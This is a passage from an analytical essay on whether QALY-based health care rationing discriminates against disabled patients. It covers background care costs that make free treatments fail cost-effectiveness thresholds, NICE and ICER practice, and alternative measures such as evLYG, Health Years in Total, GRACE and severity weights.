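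Men are also bad converters of treatment into QALYs in one respect. They die younger than women on average, so saving a 20-year-old man can be expected to bring fewer QALYs than saving a woman of the same age. Lippert-Rasmussen observes that no critic has accused the QALY method of denying men's equal worth. He argues that if the method is compatible with men's equal worth, it is also compatible with disabled people's equal worth.

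The lack of protest is weak evidence. Many people would call it unjust if a hospital put every man behind every woman in the queue for a liver, and they probably haven't complained because hospitals don't do this. The example could equally suggest that giving bad converters low priority is unfair to men too.

Critics can find more support in Hellman's general theory of discrimination, which holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. Whether an action demeans people depends partly on what it means in a particular society. Lippert-Rasmussen grants that ranking by QALYs may well demean disabled people today, but adds that its meaning could change, so the method is not inherently wrong. This is a fair reply to the claim that the method is always unjust, but it is much less useful to a health service, which has to decide how to treat disabled people in the society that exists now.

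The legal philosopher Sophia Moreau thinks depriving people of basic goods can also be wrongful discrimination, and gives the example of Indigenous people in Canada who lack clean water. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that Canada could supply them with clean water without taking it from anyone else. When health care is scarce, somebody has to go without, so a disabled patient going without does not by itself show that the payer treated them as inferior.

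Ines is a bad converter too, because her care costs more for the same gain. If poor conversion is a fair reason to put Deepak second, it is an equally fair reason to put Ines second. But the economist Amartya Sen's work on conversion suggests that converting resources badly could be a reason to receive more of them. *Disability and Health Care Rationing* cites his point that people differ in how much they can get from the same resource, and uses it to argue that disabled people lose out when a service doesn't account for those differences.

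In another of Lippert-Rasmussen's examples, only the cost differs between older and younger people. A future disease can strike at any age and will put unvaccinated people into a coma for 20 years. The vaccine costs much more for older people. A payer could give extra weight to older people's QALYs and vaccinate them first, but it would then protect fewer people, and none of them would benefit more than the younger people left out. Lippert-Rasmussen finds this worse than putting older people at a disadvantage.

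His conclusion is convincing for age, because everyone who grows old was young first. Vaccinating the young first helps everyone at one age and disadvantages them at another, and it lowers the risk that any given person will lose 20 years at some point in life. But Valentina will probably never need the kind of operation Ines needs, so when money is saved on Ines, Ines bears the whole loss and other patients get the benefit.

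Lippert-Rasmussen rejects the claim that rationing is justified only if it is cost-effective. Employers may hire the best-qualified applicant even if hiring someone else would produce more well-being, and many people want schools to give children equal opportunities even if that is somewhat less efficient. He expects similar values to justify spending more on disabled and older patients than would be cost-effective. On this view, a payer could fund Ines's transplant at £20,000 per QALY even if the money would bring more health elsewhere, but he gives no rule for how much more the payer should be willing to pay.

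## Patients whose continued care costs more than the threshold

Ines's transplant is expensive, but afterwards she needs no more care than anyone else. Other patients need expensive care every year. Grace, for example, breathes with a ventilator at home, and her equipment and carers cost £40,000 a year (an invented figure). She catches pneumonia, and £20 of antibiotics would save her life. A payer that counts everything it will spend because she survives has to add £40,000 to the price of the antibiotics for each year she lives.

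### When a free treatment is too expensive

Suppose a patient will die without a treatment. With it they will live another *L* years, each with a quality weight of *q* and a background cost of *c*. The price of the treatment is *P* and the threshold is *k*. The patient gains *L* × *q* QALYs. The payer spends *P* on the treatment and *L* × *c* on the care that follows, so the treatment passes if

P + (L × c) ≤ k × L × q

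Rearranging this gives the highest price the payer will accept:

highest price = L × (kq − c)

With a threshold of £25,000, *kq* is £25,000 for a year at full weight and £13,750 for a year at 0.55. If the background cost for the year is higher than *kq*, the highest price that meets the threshold is below zero, so the treatment fails the threshold even if the manufacturer gives it away.

If Grace would live for ten more years at a weight of 0.55, the highest price is 10 × (£13,750 − £40,000), or −£262,500. Counting her years at full weight raises it to −£150,000. Full weight would make the highest price positive for a patient whose care costs £20,000 a year, but not for Grace, because her care costs more than the threshold and no weight is higher than 1.

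A more effective treatment would look even worse in Grace's case. Doubling the years gained doubles the price the payer will accept for Valentina's treatment, but for Grace it doubles the shortfall. The highest price for a drug that gave her 20 years at full weight would be −£300,000. Discounting brings these figures closer to zero, but it can't make a negative price positive as long as the payer discounts costs and health at the same rate.

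The background cost counts against Grace only when a treatment extends her life. If she needs cataract surgery, the payer will be paying for her ventilator whether or not she can see, so the £40,000 cancels out. A treatment that let her breathe unaided would save £40,000 a year and look like good value. The payer would therefore fund both treatments but count her survival on the ventilator as a loss. Negative quality weights lead to a similar result, but a value set can omit them, whereas the carers' wages are a real expense.

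### Medicines that fail at a price of zero

NICE met this problem with pertuzumab, a drug for advanced breast cancer. Patients take it with two older drugs, trastuzumab and docetaxel, until the cancer progresses. Pertuzumab delays progression by about six months, so the NHS also pays for about six more months of the older treatment. The manufacturer told NICE that, on the assumptions NICE's reviewers preferred, pertuzumab would not be cost-effective at any price. NICE held back its final guidance and asked its Decision Support Unit, a group of university researchers, to study the problem. The unit's report was *Assessing technologies that are not cost-effective at a zero price* (Davis, 2014).

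The table applies the price formula to three groups of patients from that report. It uses £30,000 per QALY, which was then the top of NICE's range, and assumes that the new drug is free and that its only effect is to add time in the state described.

| Where patients spend the added time | Yearly cost of other care | Quality weight | Highest price per added year | Highest price with a weight of 1 |
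|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced breast cancer, before it progresses | £27,253 | 0.785 | −£3,703 | £2,747 |
| Advanced cancer of the urinary tract, after it progresses | £16,080 | 0.25 | −£8,580 | £13,920 |
| Kidney failure, on dialysis | £15,643 | 0.6735 | £4,562 | £14,357 |

All three groups have a positive price at a weight of 1, so none of them is quite like Grace. Their care is expensive, but a free drug fails only when the weight is also low. The breast cancer patients come closest to failing on cost alone.

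Most of the cost of their care is the price of trastuzumab. NICE had approved it years earlier at a cost per QALY not far below the threshold, so a new drug that keeps patients on trastuzumab longer can add little cost of its own before exceeding the threshold. Any company that prices a life-extending drug up to the threshold has this effect on the next one. These patients' care is expensive partly because of the price a manufacturer chose. Davis points out that the problem should ease when cheaper copies of trastuzumab arrive, or if companies offer a discount on both drugs together. Neither change would help someone like Grace much, because her costs are mostly wages.

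A drug can also exceed the threshold at a price of zero because it is expensive to administer. Cetuximab, for head and neck cancer, would have cost £37,403 per QALY even if the NHS had received it free. About 95 per cent of the extra cost came from administering drugs, mainly because patients needed cetuximab so often. This cost came from the treatment rather than from keeping the patient alive, so an equally effective tablet might have met the threshold.

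The dialysis figure dates from 2007. At today's lower limit of £25,000 per QALY, it would leave a margin of £1,195 for each added year, which an 8 per cent rise in the cost of dialysis would use up. Large (2026), in *The impact of inflation on incremental costs in HTA*, reports that NHS unit costs have risen steadily in almost every category of care while thresholds tend to stay fixed. In the decades before NICE's threshold rose, an increase in nurses' pay could move a group of patients from just inside the limit to outside it, even if the patients' health and the effectiveness of the treatment had not changed.

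### Duchenne muscular dystrophy

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that gradually weakens the muscles. Children with it, nearly all boys, lose the ability to walk, then the use of their arms, and usually die young of heart or lung failure. In *Discriminatory Properties of the Quality Adjusted Life Year Based Cost Effectiveness Analyses* (*Value in Health*, December 2024), Klimchak, Sedita and colleagues estimated what a payer should be willing to pay for an imaginary drug, using a model with five states, from early disease to death. They compared five-year-olds who could still walk with 13-year-olds who no longer could.

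The 98 per cent price gap mentioned earlier, for a drug that delayed the disease equally in both groups, appeared at thresholds of $150,000 per QALY or more. At $100,000 or less, no price was acceptable for the older group, even if the drug halted the disease's progression indefinitely.

*The Paradox of Life Extension with Traditional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Sedita, Klimchak and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, separates the effect of living longer from the effect of staying healthier. It uses weights of 0.73 and 0.64 for the two stages at which patients can walk, and 0.21 and 0.18 for the two at which they can't. The table gives the results for the 13-year-olds at $100,000 per QALY. Each drug pauses something for ten years, and all figures are discounted.

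| What the drug delays | QALYs gained | Change in other medical costs | Highest price per year of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression and death | 1.32 | +$193,301 | −$3,719 |
| Progression only | 0.13 | −$47,347 | $5,748 |
| Death only | 1.10 | +$274,407 | −$9,928 |

The first drug brings ten times as many QALYs as the second, but the payer would buy the second and refuse the first even if it were free. The second drug doesn't extend patients' lives, but it shortens the time they spend in the most expensive stage of the disease. Sedita and colleagues call this a paradox, and few families would choose the second drug.

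The price formula applies exactly to the drug that only delays death. The drug adds about 6.1 years after discounting, all in the last stage, where the quality weight is 0.18 and medical care costs about $44,900 a year. At $100,000 per QALY, the limit on yearly cost at that weight is $18,000, so each added year counts as a loss of about $26,900.

Both the low weight and the high cost contribute to that loss, and the threshold determines which matters more. Sedita and colleagues also used the equal value of life years gained (evLYG), which gave every added year a weight of 0.851, the general population's average. At a threshold of $100,000, the drug then had a positive price of $14,862 a year. At $50,000 it was still not cost-effective at any price, because each added year was valued at $42,550 (0.851 × $50,000), less than a year's care costs. At the thresholds Americans commonly use, these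 patients lose out mainly because of their quality weight. In a country with similar costs and a lower threshold, they could lose out because of cost.

Three of the five authors work for Sarepta Therapeutics, which sells drugs for Duchenne and would benefit from a method that supported higher prices. The drugs in the study are hypothetical, and the team chose a disease in which the problem is especially severe. But the arithmetic follows from the published inputs, and ICER, the American non-profit, had built the model for its own assessment.

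A defender of QALYs could fairly object that the two groups in the 2024 study don't benefit equally in quality of life, since the drug keeps the younger boys walking while the older ones remain in wheelchairs. In the follow-up, however, the older boys gain more years of life from the drug that delays both progression and death, about 6.1 discounted years compared with 4.9 for the younger boys. The payer would still reject the drug for the older boys even if it were free. This result depends heavily on the fall in the quality-of-life weight from 0.64 to 0.21 when a boy stops walking, although Sedita and colleagues note that boys at that stage generally go to school, write, and feed themselves.

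### How NICE and ICER respond

Davis recommended counting every cost to the NHS and social care that differs between the new treatment and the old one. A committee that wanted to approve a drug despite the result could then do so openly, on ethical or legal grounds.

NICE's current manual is more lenient. The main analysis must include the costs of the condition under assessment in any added years, but leaves out costs unrelated to that condition or to the treatment. If a treatment extends the lives of people whose existing care is expensive or would not itself be cost-effective, the committee may also consider a second analysis with the background care costs removed. In considering both analyses, it asks, among other things, how far the result depends on factors outside the treatment and whether a commercial deal could solve the problem. It also asks whether the expensive care is separate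 from direct consequences of the treatment, such as side effects or the cost of giving it, which would be hard to show for cetuximab.

The clause would let a committee approve a drug for patients like Grace, but it doesn't require approval or set how much weight the second analysis should get. Two committees could therefore look at the same pair of figures and reach opposite decisions without breaking a rule.

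Whether a cost counts as related also depends on how analysts define the condition. Cinacalcet treats overactive parathyroid glands, which almost everyone with kidney failure develops. Analysts should leave out dialysis as an unrelated cost if the condition is the overactive glands, but include it if the condition is kidney failure. In NICE's appraisal, both the manufacturer and the independent assessors left dialysis out of their main analysis, a choice Davis calls fairly arbitrary.

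When Davis wrote, NICE's policy on social value judgements gave some patients stronger protection. Under it, NICE could not recommend a treatment for most people and refuse it to a smaller group only because that group's background care cost more. For instance, NICE could not have refused dialysis patients a heart drug it approved for everyone else just because dialysis is expensive. But the policy did not help when everyone who needed a treatment had high background costs. If only dialysis patients need a drug, there are no patients with lower costs to bring down the average.

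In the United States, ICER (2025) tells its analysts to include all future health care costs in the main analysis, including those unrelated to the condition. If a treatment that improves health then misses the cost-effectiveness threshold even at a price of zero, or meets it only at an unrealistically low price, the analysts run a separate scenario. They remove the unrelated costs first, then the related costs of care other than the treatments being compared, "until a realistic price is achieved". ICER can base its recommended price on this scenario if its review team thinks that appropriate.

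This is a strange way to choose which costs to count, because the analysts stop removing them when the answer looks acceptable. It can also lead to a higher price for a worse drug. For 13-year-olds with Duchenne, at a threshold of $200,000 per QALY and with all costs included, a drug that delays both progression and death is cost-effective at up to $4,240 a year. A drug that delays only death isn't cost-effective even if it's free, so it qualifies for the scenario. With all other medical costs removed, its 1.10 QALYs justify a price of about $13,300 a year. The drug that does less for patients then gets about three times the price, unless the analysts decide that $4,240 is unrealistically low.

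### Whether future costs should count

Grima, Bernard and colleagues (2012), in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Therapies for Chronic Kidney Disease Patients on Dialysis*, argued that cost-effectiveness analyses should leave out the cost of dialysis when a treatment extends patients' lives without changing how much dialysis they need at any given time. Health services had already decided to provide dialysis although it was poor value by the usual standard. Counting its cost again when assessing other treatments for these patients could deny them drugs that other people receive, "due solely to the high background cost of dialysis itself".

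Van Baal, Meltzer and Brouwer (2013) replied in *Pharmacoeconomic Guidelines Should Prescribe Inclusion of Indirect Medical Costs!* that a patient who lives longer on dialysis needs more dialysis, and that the money for it could have treated somebody else. They accused Grima and colleagues of starting from the conclusion that the treatment should be funded and then excluding whatever counted against it. They asked whether, by the same reasoning, analysts should also ignore that a treatment works less well in some patients.

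Grace's antibiotics cost £20 and give her ten QALYs if her years are counted at full weight. That is £2 per QALY if the payer leaves out her ventilator and carers, and about £40,000 if it includes them. Her ten years of care cost £400,000, the same as Ines's transplant, so at £15,000 per QALY each takes 26.7 QALYs from other patients, a loss that the £2 figure leaves out.

Economists have been arguing about costs like these since the 1990s. They usually divide them into three kinds, which *Future Costs in Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (de Vries, van Baal and Brouwer, 2018) illustrates with a person who survives a heart attack. Later visits to a cardiologist are related medical costs, treatment for a broken leg is an unrelated medical cost, and food and housing are non-medical costs. Nearly everyone agrees that related medical costs should be counted.

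Alan Garber and Charles Phelps argued in 1997 that analysts could include unrelated costs or leave them out, provided they were consistent and adjusted the threshold to match, and that treatments would rank in the same order either way. But their model assumed that people consume exactly what they produce at every age, which is false of children and most retired people. David Meltzer dropped that assumption in *Accounting for Future Costs in Medical Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, published the same year, and found that the ranking can change. Only treatments that extend life add these future costs, so leaving the costs out gives such treatments an unfair advantage over those that only improve life, especially among older patients.

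In *Future costs, fixed health care budgets, and the decision rules*, van Baal and colleagues later reached the same conclusion about medical costs for a health service with a fixed budget. If the service ignores the cost of the care that survivors will need, it can adopt treatments that produce less health than the ones they displace.

De Vries and colleagues also make an argument from consistency, which they take from the economist John Nyman. Analysts use data on people who received ordinary medical care all their lives to estimate how long and how well a vaccinated child will live, so the QALYs already include the benefit of treating that child's later illnesses. It is therefore inconsistent to count those QALYs and leave out the cost of the treatment. The same is true of Grace, who will gain ten years from the antibiotics only if somebody keeps the ventilator running.

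The amounts can be large for ordinary patients too. In a Dutch assessment of a heart failure drug, adding unrelated medical costs raised the cost per QALY by more than half, though the drug still counted as cost-effective. Experts remain divided on whether to include unrelated health care costs. In *Consensus-based cross-European recommendations for the identification, measurement and valuation of costs*, 53 per cent of a panel favoured including them in the first round of voting and 50 per cent in the second. Opponents mainly objected that the calculation needs too many assumptions. The steering committee still recommended including the costs for treatments that extend life.

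Meltzer's full position is to count everything survivors consume, minus what they earn, which goes further than most health agencies would. This puts people who are too disabled to work at a further disadvantage. De Vries and colleagues think an agency should include non-medical costs only if it takes society's point of view and also counts the benefits of what survivors consume. It is unclear whether QALYs capture those benefits.

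Van Baal and colleagues have the stronger argument about what a treatment costs. Other patients lose just as much to pay for Grace's care whether or not an analyst labels that care unrelated. But that doesn't mean her care should count against her in the same way as the price of a drug. Grima and colleagues' point about dialysis is stronger as a point about what the payer has already agreed to do.

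Suppose a man's dialysis costs £40,000 a year and each year has a quality weight of 0.67. The payer funds it because he would die without it, even though it costs about £60,000 per QALY and the threshold is £25,000. He then develops heart disease, and a free tablet would give him another year. At the threshold, that year is worth £16,750, but it would also require £40,000 of dialysis. The highest price the payer could accept for the tablet is therefore −£23,250, so it refuses the tablet even though it is free. If his heart had been healthy, the payer would have funded the same year of dialysis without applying the threshold, so its willingness to keep him alive on dialysis would depend on which organ was failing.

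The payer could restore consistency by withdrawing dialysis. Davis suggests reviewing existing treatments that are poor value, but few people would accept withdrawing dialysis from patients who would die within weeks without it. If the payer continues with dialysis, it needs a reason for spending more than the threshold on this man's life, and it is hard to think of one that would stop applying when he needs the tablet. The same reasoning applies to Grace, since the payer already provides her ventilator.

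Van Baal and colleagues allow for this. They want analysts to report the full cost and decision-makers to ask openly whether they are willing to give up more health elsewhere for a particular group. But a committee under pressure may give more weight to the cost than to the ethical reason, because only the cost is a precise figure. Leaving the cost out protects patients like Grace more reliably, but it does so by hiding from the payer how much other patients give up for them.

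## Measures proposed to replace or correct the QALY

Counting every year of life as 1 would make Deepak's survival count as much as Valentina's, but it would give no value to Yin's operation, because a year with paraplegia would already count as a full year. Economists and philosophers have proposed several measures intended to value Deepak's survival fairly while still giving some value to Yin's operation.

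### The QALY trap

Peter Ubel and his co-authors wrote in 2000 that the QALY model "has us trapped". John and colleagues show how the trap follows from beliefs that most people share. Suppose a treatment could save Deepak's life and cure his paraplegia at the same time. Each of these claims then looks hard to deny:

- Saving Deepak's life is as valuable as saving Valentina's, even if he stays paraplegic.
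- Saving Deepak and curing him is better than saving him and leaving him paraplegic.
- An option that is better than a second option is also better than anything exactly as good as the second.
- Options with the same outcome are equally good.

If saving Deepak is as valuable as saving Valentina, and curing him adds further value, then saving and curing Deepak is better than saving Valentina. But either way one person lives for 20 years in full health and the other dies, so the outcomes are the same and at least one of the two claims must be false.

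Using QALYs avoids the contradiction but means rejecting the equal value of the two lives, while counting only life-years means rejecting the value of the cure. Frances Kamm accepts both and rejects the claim about ranking. John and colleagues object with a case from an emergency room. The doctors have one treatment and are about to toss a coin between a patient who is normally healthy and one who is chronically ill. Then a third patient, Needy, arrives. Needy is also chronically ill, but the treatment would cure Needy's illness as well as save Needy's life. Kamm's rule ranks Needy ahead of the other chronically ill patient, so the doctors send that patient away and toss the coin between Needy and the healthy patient. The healthy patient wins. The patient they sent away lost an even chance of survival because Needy arrived, even though the doctors didn't treat Needy either.

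Kamm's rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding another option should not change how the existing options rank against each other.

Ubel and colleagues suggested treating life-saving and cure as separate decisions. A payer would value all life-saving treatments equally, whatever state they leave the patient in, and would value cures only when no life was at stake. John and colleagues reply that the payer would then spend more on separate treatments to save and then cure a patient than on a single treatment that does both.

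### Equal value of life years gained

The equal value of life years gained (evLYG) puts a similar separation into a formula. Let *A* be the years a treatment adds and *N* the years the patient would have lived anyway. Let *q₀* and *q₁* be the quality weights without and with the treatment. If the treatment lengthens life and the weights stay constant,

QALYs gained = A × q₁ + N × (q₁ − q₀)

evLYG = A × 0.851 + N × (q₁ − q₀)

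Campbell, Whittington and Pearson (2023), in *An Alternative Measure of Health for Value Assessment*, value each added year of life at 0.851, the average quality weight in a sample of 1,134 American adults. An older version of the measure, by Erik Nord and others, valued added years at 1. Campbell and colleagues prefer the average because it keeps the results closer to QALYs. In their example, a patient would live seven years at a weight of 0.5 without treatment, and treatment raises the weight to 0.7 and adds two years. The gain is 2.8 QALYs, or 3.1 when the two added years are valued at 0.851.

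Valentina and Deepak now gain 17.02 each. Deepak's gain rises from 11, and Valentina's falls from 20 because her years were better than average. Yin's operation adds no years, so it keeps its full value of 18.

The evLYG's main fault is that it ignores quality of life in the added years. A treatment that saved Deepak and cured his paraplegia would score 17.02, the same as one that only saved him. If he instead had the transplant and took a pill for paraplegia the next day, the two would score 17.02 and 9, a total of 26.02. John and colleagues found the same anomaly in Ubel's proposal. The measure can also rank treatments in the opposite order to every patient's preference. Suppose one treatment for a fatal disease gives 20 years at a weight of 0.3 and another gives 19 years in full health. The first scores higher, 17.02 to 16.17, even though it leaves patients very ill.

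The ranking can also depend on which treatment patients already receive. Campbell and colleagues give an example in which treatment A brings 20 years at a quality weight of 0.9 and treatment B brings 22.4 years at 0.8. If A is the existing treatment, B extends life and scores 18.04 against A's 18, so the payer switches to B. Once B is the existing treatment, A does not extend life, so the formula gives ordinary QALYs, 18 for A and 17.92 for B, and the payer switches back to A.

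Darius Lakdawalla and Jason Doctor prove in *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* that evLYG can produce such reversals whenever the standard treatment changes. They use the older weight of 1 for an added year. In one of their examples, two new drugs gain 2.84 and 2.61 over the existing treatment, but the drug with the larger gain is 0.09 worse when the two are compared directly. An agency would have to redo its old comparisons each time a better treatment came into use.

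Paulden, Sampson and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Inconsistencies in the Health Years in Total*, found the same instability and advised decision-makers to avoid the measure. Campbell and colleagues consider such reversals very unlikely, because they require a treatment that lengthens life but worsens its quality enough to reduce total QALYs. In 32 comparisons from assessments of 11 drugs, they found none where Health Years in Total and QALYs disagreed about whether a treatment was beneficial. They propose reporting QALYs as well and being cautious when the two give opposite results.

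The instability matters less in practice than ignoring the quality of added years, which affects the assessment of every life-extending treatment. ICER's *Value Assessment Framework* (2023) partly acknowledges this. ICER uses evLYG to set the top of its recommended price range but still reports QALYs, because they may sometimes better reflect how severely ill patients weigh a longer life against a better one.

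In the 32 comparisons, the gain was on average 16 per cent larger in evLYG than in QALYs. About a third showed no difference, because the treatment did not extend life. Campbell and colleagues accept that, on a strict view of opportunity cost, the threshold should be about 16 per cent lower, but they think it reasonable to leave it unchanged because the estimates are so uncertain. If it is unchanged, a payer will spend more on many life-extending drugs, and the patients who lose care as a result may also be disabled.

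### Health Years in Total

Basu, Carlson and Veenstra, in *Health Years in Total*, set out to keep equal value for added years without ignoring how good those years are. Their measure adds length and quality together instead of multiplying them. In the same notation,

Health Years in Total gained = A + (N + A) × (q₁ − q₀)

Each added year counts as 1, and any improvement in quality counts over the whole time the patient lives with the treatment. Valentina and Deepak each gain 20, because the transplant changes neither one's quality weight. Saving Deepak and curing his paraplegia scores 20 + 20 × 0.45, or 29, whether one treatment does both or a separate treatment does each.

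This removes the anomaly in evLYG but denies that equal outcomes have equal value. Saving and curing Deepak scores 29 and saving Valentina scores 20, although each would live for 20 years in full health. Kamm has offered the possible defence that the treatment gives Deepak two gains, life and health, and Valentina only one. John and colleagues answer that without treatment Deepak would be dead rather than alive with paraplegia, so the treatment does no more for him than for her.

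The same difficulty appears in the formula, which needs a value for *q₀* even when the patient would die without treatment. For example, surgeons remove the voice box to save some patients from cancer, leaving them with 20 years at a weight of 0.8. If the analyst assumes that these patients would otherwise have been in full health, the operation scores 20 − 20 × 0.2, or 16. If the analyst assumes that the cancer would have held them at 0.5, it scores 20 + 20 × 0.3, or 26. Neither assumption describes what would have happened, because the patients would have died. Paulden and colleagues list this "counterfactual" quality of life among their objections.

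They also show that Health Years in Total can violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Lakdawalla and Doctor explain that the measure counts quality over the survival time of whichever treatment keeps patients alive longest. Suppose a patient can have 10 years at 0.6 or 8 years at 0.78. The longest survival is 10 years, so the first treatment scores 10 + (0.6 × 10) = 16 and the second scores 8 + (0.78 × 10) = 15.8. If a third treatment offers 14 years at 0.3, the longest survival becomes 14 years, and the scores become 18.4 for the first treatment, 18.92 for the second and 18.2 for the third. Adding the third treatment reverses the order of the first two, even though it scores lowest.

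Replying in *Logical Inconsistencies With Expected Utility Theory May Align Better With Patient Preferences* (2024), Anirban Basu concedes the violation but argues that a measure can be fit for use without satisfying the principle. He cites research in which people valued longer life more than better quality of life when both brought the same number of QALYs, and argues that Health Years in Total fits such preferences better. In *Author Reply* (2024), Paulden's group repeats its advice to avoid the measure and says an agency would struggle to defend such a violation in court.

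Basu gives good reason to doubt that people value life by multiplying length by quality. But this does not justify preferring one treatment to another because of a third that nobody will use. A drug company could also exploit this weakness by arguing over which treatments belong in the comparison.

### Generalized Risk-Adjusted Cost-Effectiveness

Generalized Risk-Adjusted Cost-Effectiveness (GRACE, no connection with the patient on the ventilator) starts from the idea that improvements in health matter more to people in poor health. Going from a quality weight of 0.2 to 0.3 may be worth more to someone than going from 0.8 to 0.9. An analyst therefore converts each weight *q* into a value *W*(*q*), using a curve that rises quickly at first and then flattens. The analyst then divides by the value of the patient's health before the present illness, *W*(*b*):

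GRACE gain = A × W(q₁) ÷ W(b) + N × (W(q₁) − W(q₀)) ÷ W(b)

After the transplant, Valentina will return to the weight of 1 she had before her liver failed, and Deepak will return to his earlier 0.55. Both divisions give 1, so each patient gains 20. Saving Deepak and also curing him scores about 31 with the curve Lakdawalla and Doctor use in their worked example, *W*(*q*) = *q* to the power 0.7178. He would then have the same outcome as Valentina, so GRACE, like Health Years in Total, gives unequal value to equal outcomes.

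GRACE may not treat the two patients equally when the illness leaves lasting damage. Suppose the drugs that protect the new liver lower each patient's quality of life. If they cut each patient's quality-of-life weight by 10%, Valentina's falls from 1 to 0.9 and Deepak's from 0.55 to 0.495, and both still gain about 18.5. If they instead subtract 0.1 from each weight, Deepak's falls to 0.45, and he gains 17.3 while Valentina still gains 18.5. Lakdawalla and Doctor prove that GRACE treats the two equally if illness lowers everyone's weight by the same proportion and the curve has the shape known as constant relative risk aversion.

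They admit that the data may contradict the assumptions, but suggest that an agency could keep them anyway for the sake of equality, since economic models simplify reality in other ways too. An agency that did so would be choosing to treat disabled patients equally despite its evidence about what people value. That may be the right choice, but an agency that used evLYG would be making it more openly.

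GRACE passes the consistency tests that evLYG and Health Years in Total fail. Lakdawalla helped to develop GRACE, so he has an interest in the result, but the counterexamples to the other two measures are easy to check by hand. Some matter very little. In one, a new treatment scores worse than an old one but better than an improved version of the old one, and the differences are only a few thousandths of a year.

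### Severity weights

A payer can also keep QALYs but give them more weight when a condition is severe. Under the scheme NICE introduced in 2022, analysts estimate how many QALYs people with the condition can expect under current care and subtract this from the average for people of the same age and sex. They multiply the QALYs from a new treatment by 1.2 if the loss is at least 12 QALYs or 85 per cent of that average, and by 1.7 if it is at least 18 QALYs or 95 per cent.

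Deepak and Valentina will both die without a transplant, so each would lose all their remaining QALYs and gets the weight of 1.7. Deepak's 11 QALYs become 18.7 and Valentina's 20 become 34. At £25,000 per QALY, the most a payer would spend on Deepak's transplant rises from £275,000 to £467,500, enough to cover the £300,000 operation it had refused. But if there is only one liver, the weight does not improve his chance of getting it. His total is still 55 per cent of Valentina's, and the gap between them has grown from 9 QALYs to 15.3.

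Severity weights also miss many disabled people. Paraplegia, at a weight of 0.55, takes away far less than 85 per cent of a person's expected QALYs, so someone who has it qualifies only if they are young enough to lose 12 QALYs over the rest of their life. A man of 75 who could expect eight more QALYs cannot lose 12, so his treatment would get extra weight only if he lost nearly seven of the eight.

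The patients who lose care to fund these treatments may be just as ill. At a weight of 1.7, a threshold of £25,000 becomes £42,500 for each unweighted QALY. If existing services produce a QALY for £15,000, other patients lose 2.8 QALYs for each one gained, and their losses don't receive the 1.7 weight. ICER gave a similar reason in 2023 for not adding further benefits to its calculations. It argued that thresholds reflect only the health that other patients lose, so an agency that counts a new treatment's other benefits should ask whether the displaced care also provided them. ICER nevertheless announced that it would explore severity weights and GRACE.

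### Moderate prioritarianism

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. John and colleagues defend a moderate version, in which being badly off raises a patient's priority but a much larger benefit to someone else can outweigh it. Unlike NICE, they judge how badly off someone is by that person's whole life, including the part already lived.

John and colleagues compare Cecile and Roberto, who are both 40 and will live another 40 years if treated. Cecile has always been in full health, and Roberto has had a disease since birth that gives each year a weight of 0.5. If Cecile gets the treatment, she will have 80 QALYs over her life and Roberto 20. If Roberto gets it, they will have 40 each. John and colleagues expect a moderate prioritarian to treat Roberto, even though the total would be 80 QALYs instead of 100.

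They do not choose a formula, but the general form is to convert each person's lifetime QALYs into a value, *w*, that rises more and more slowly, and then to choose the treatment that makes this sum as large as possible:

w(Cecile's lifetime QALYs) + w(Roberto's lifetime QALYs)

The priority must be quite strong to favour Roberto, because treatment would double either patient's total, as in the choice behind the veil of ignorance. If *w*(*x*) is −1/*x*, a doubling counts for more when the person has less. Treating Cecile then gives a value of −0.0625 and treating Roberto gives −0.05, which is higher, so Roberto comes first. If he could live only four more years, treating him would give about −0.07, and Cecile would come first. John and colleagues also favour Cecile in the four-year case.

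Deepak's priority depends on when he became paraplegic. If he and Valentina are both 40 and he has been paraplegic since birth, he gets the liver under the same formula. If he had the accident last week, his life so far has been as good as hers, and Valentina comes first. John and colleagues accept that this is harsh but think it follows for anyone who considers whole lives. The accident therefore lowers Deepak's priority at once, and it may take decades before he regains it.

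They also consider whether extra priority insults disabled people by treating them as especially needy. They reply that disabled people should have a large part in setting the quality weights, so the extra priority would mostly go to conditions that the people who have them consider a disadvantage. A condition such as deafness might get little or no extra priority, but then it would not reduce the value assigned to saving a deaf person's life either.

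In the QALY trap, moderate prioritarianism partly gives up both equal claims. It sometimes favours Valentina and sometimes Deepak, and it can give more weight to saving and curing someone who has long been ill than to saving someone who was always well. ISPOR, the professional society for health economics, reports that Paulden and colleagues also recommend weighting QALYs for equity, because weighted QALYs can give consistent rankings. But moderate prioritarianism alone doesn't settle how large the weights should be, so someone has to choose them.

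### The Council's advice and the objection to every measure

The National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency that advises the President and Congress, reviewed the alternatives in *Alternatives to QALY-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis for Determining the Value of Prescription Drugs* (2022). It asked two federal bodies and the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute to study the alternatives or fund research on them, and to determine whether those that still rely on QALYs could be used without discrimination. The list in this recommendation includes Health Years in Total and GRACE but omits evLYG, which the Council described earlier in the document. The Council also urged ICER to keep testing methods that do not use the QALY.

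Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care has adopted an alternative to the QALY called the efficiency frontier. It compares a new drug with existing drugs for the same condition, using a measure of benefit specific to that condition, such as the number of migraine attacks a month, so no one has to decide how good it is to live with paraplegia. But the method cannot compare a migraine drug with a liver transplant, so it is little help to a payer who can't afford both. Another method, multi-criteria decision analysis, scores treatments on as many as 15 criteria and lets the payer weight each one. The payer can give extra weight to health gains for disabled people, or less weight to cost, but must still stay within the same budget.

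The Partnership to Improve Patient Care (PIPC), an American advocacy group, argues in *Understanding Alternative Methods and Metrics for Value Assessment* that every measure disadvantages patients with some conditions. For example, QALYs give less value to extending disabled people's lives, and counting life-years neglects blindness and depression, which are seldom fatal. In PIPC's view, GRACE gives less value to drugs that manage the symptoms of common conditions. PIPC therefore opposes using any single measure in American drug price negotiations.

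PIPC is right that no measure favours everyone, but the same is true of any way of sharing out a limited budget. Moving Yin up the list moves someone else down. A payer that stops measuring benefit will still leave some patients without treatment, and those patients will find it harder to learn why. PIPC's position also suits drug companies, which can defend high prices more easily when the payer has no agreed way to value a drug.

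### Which disadvantages remain

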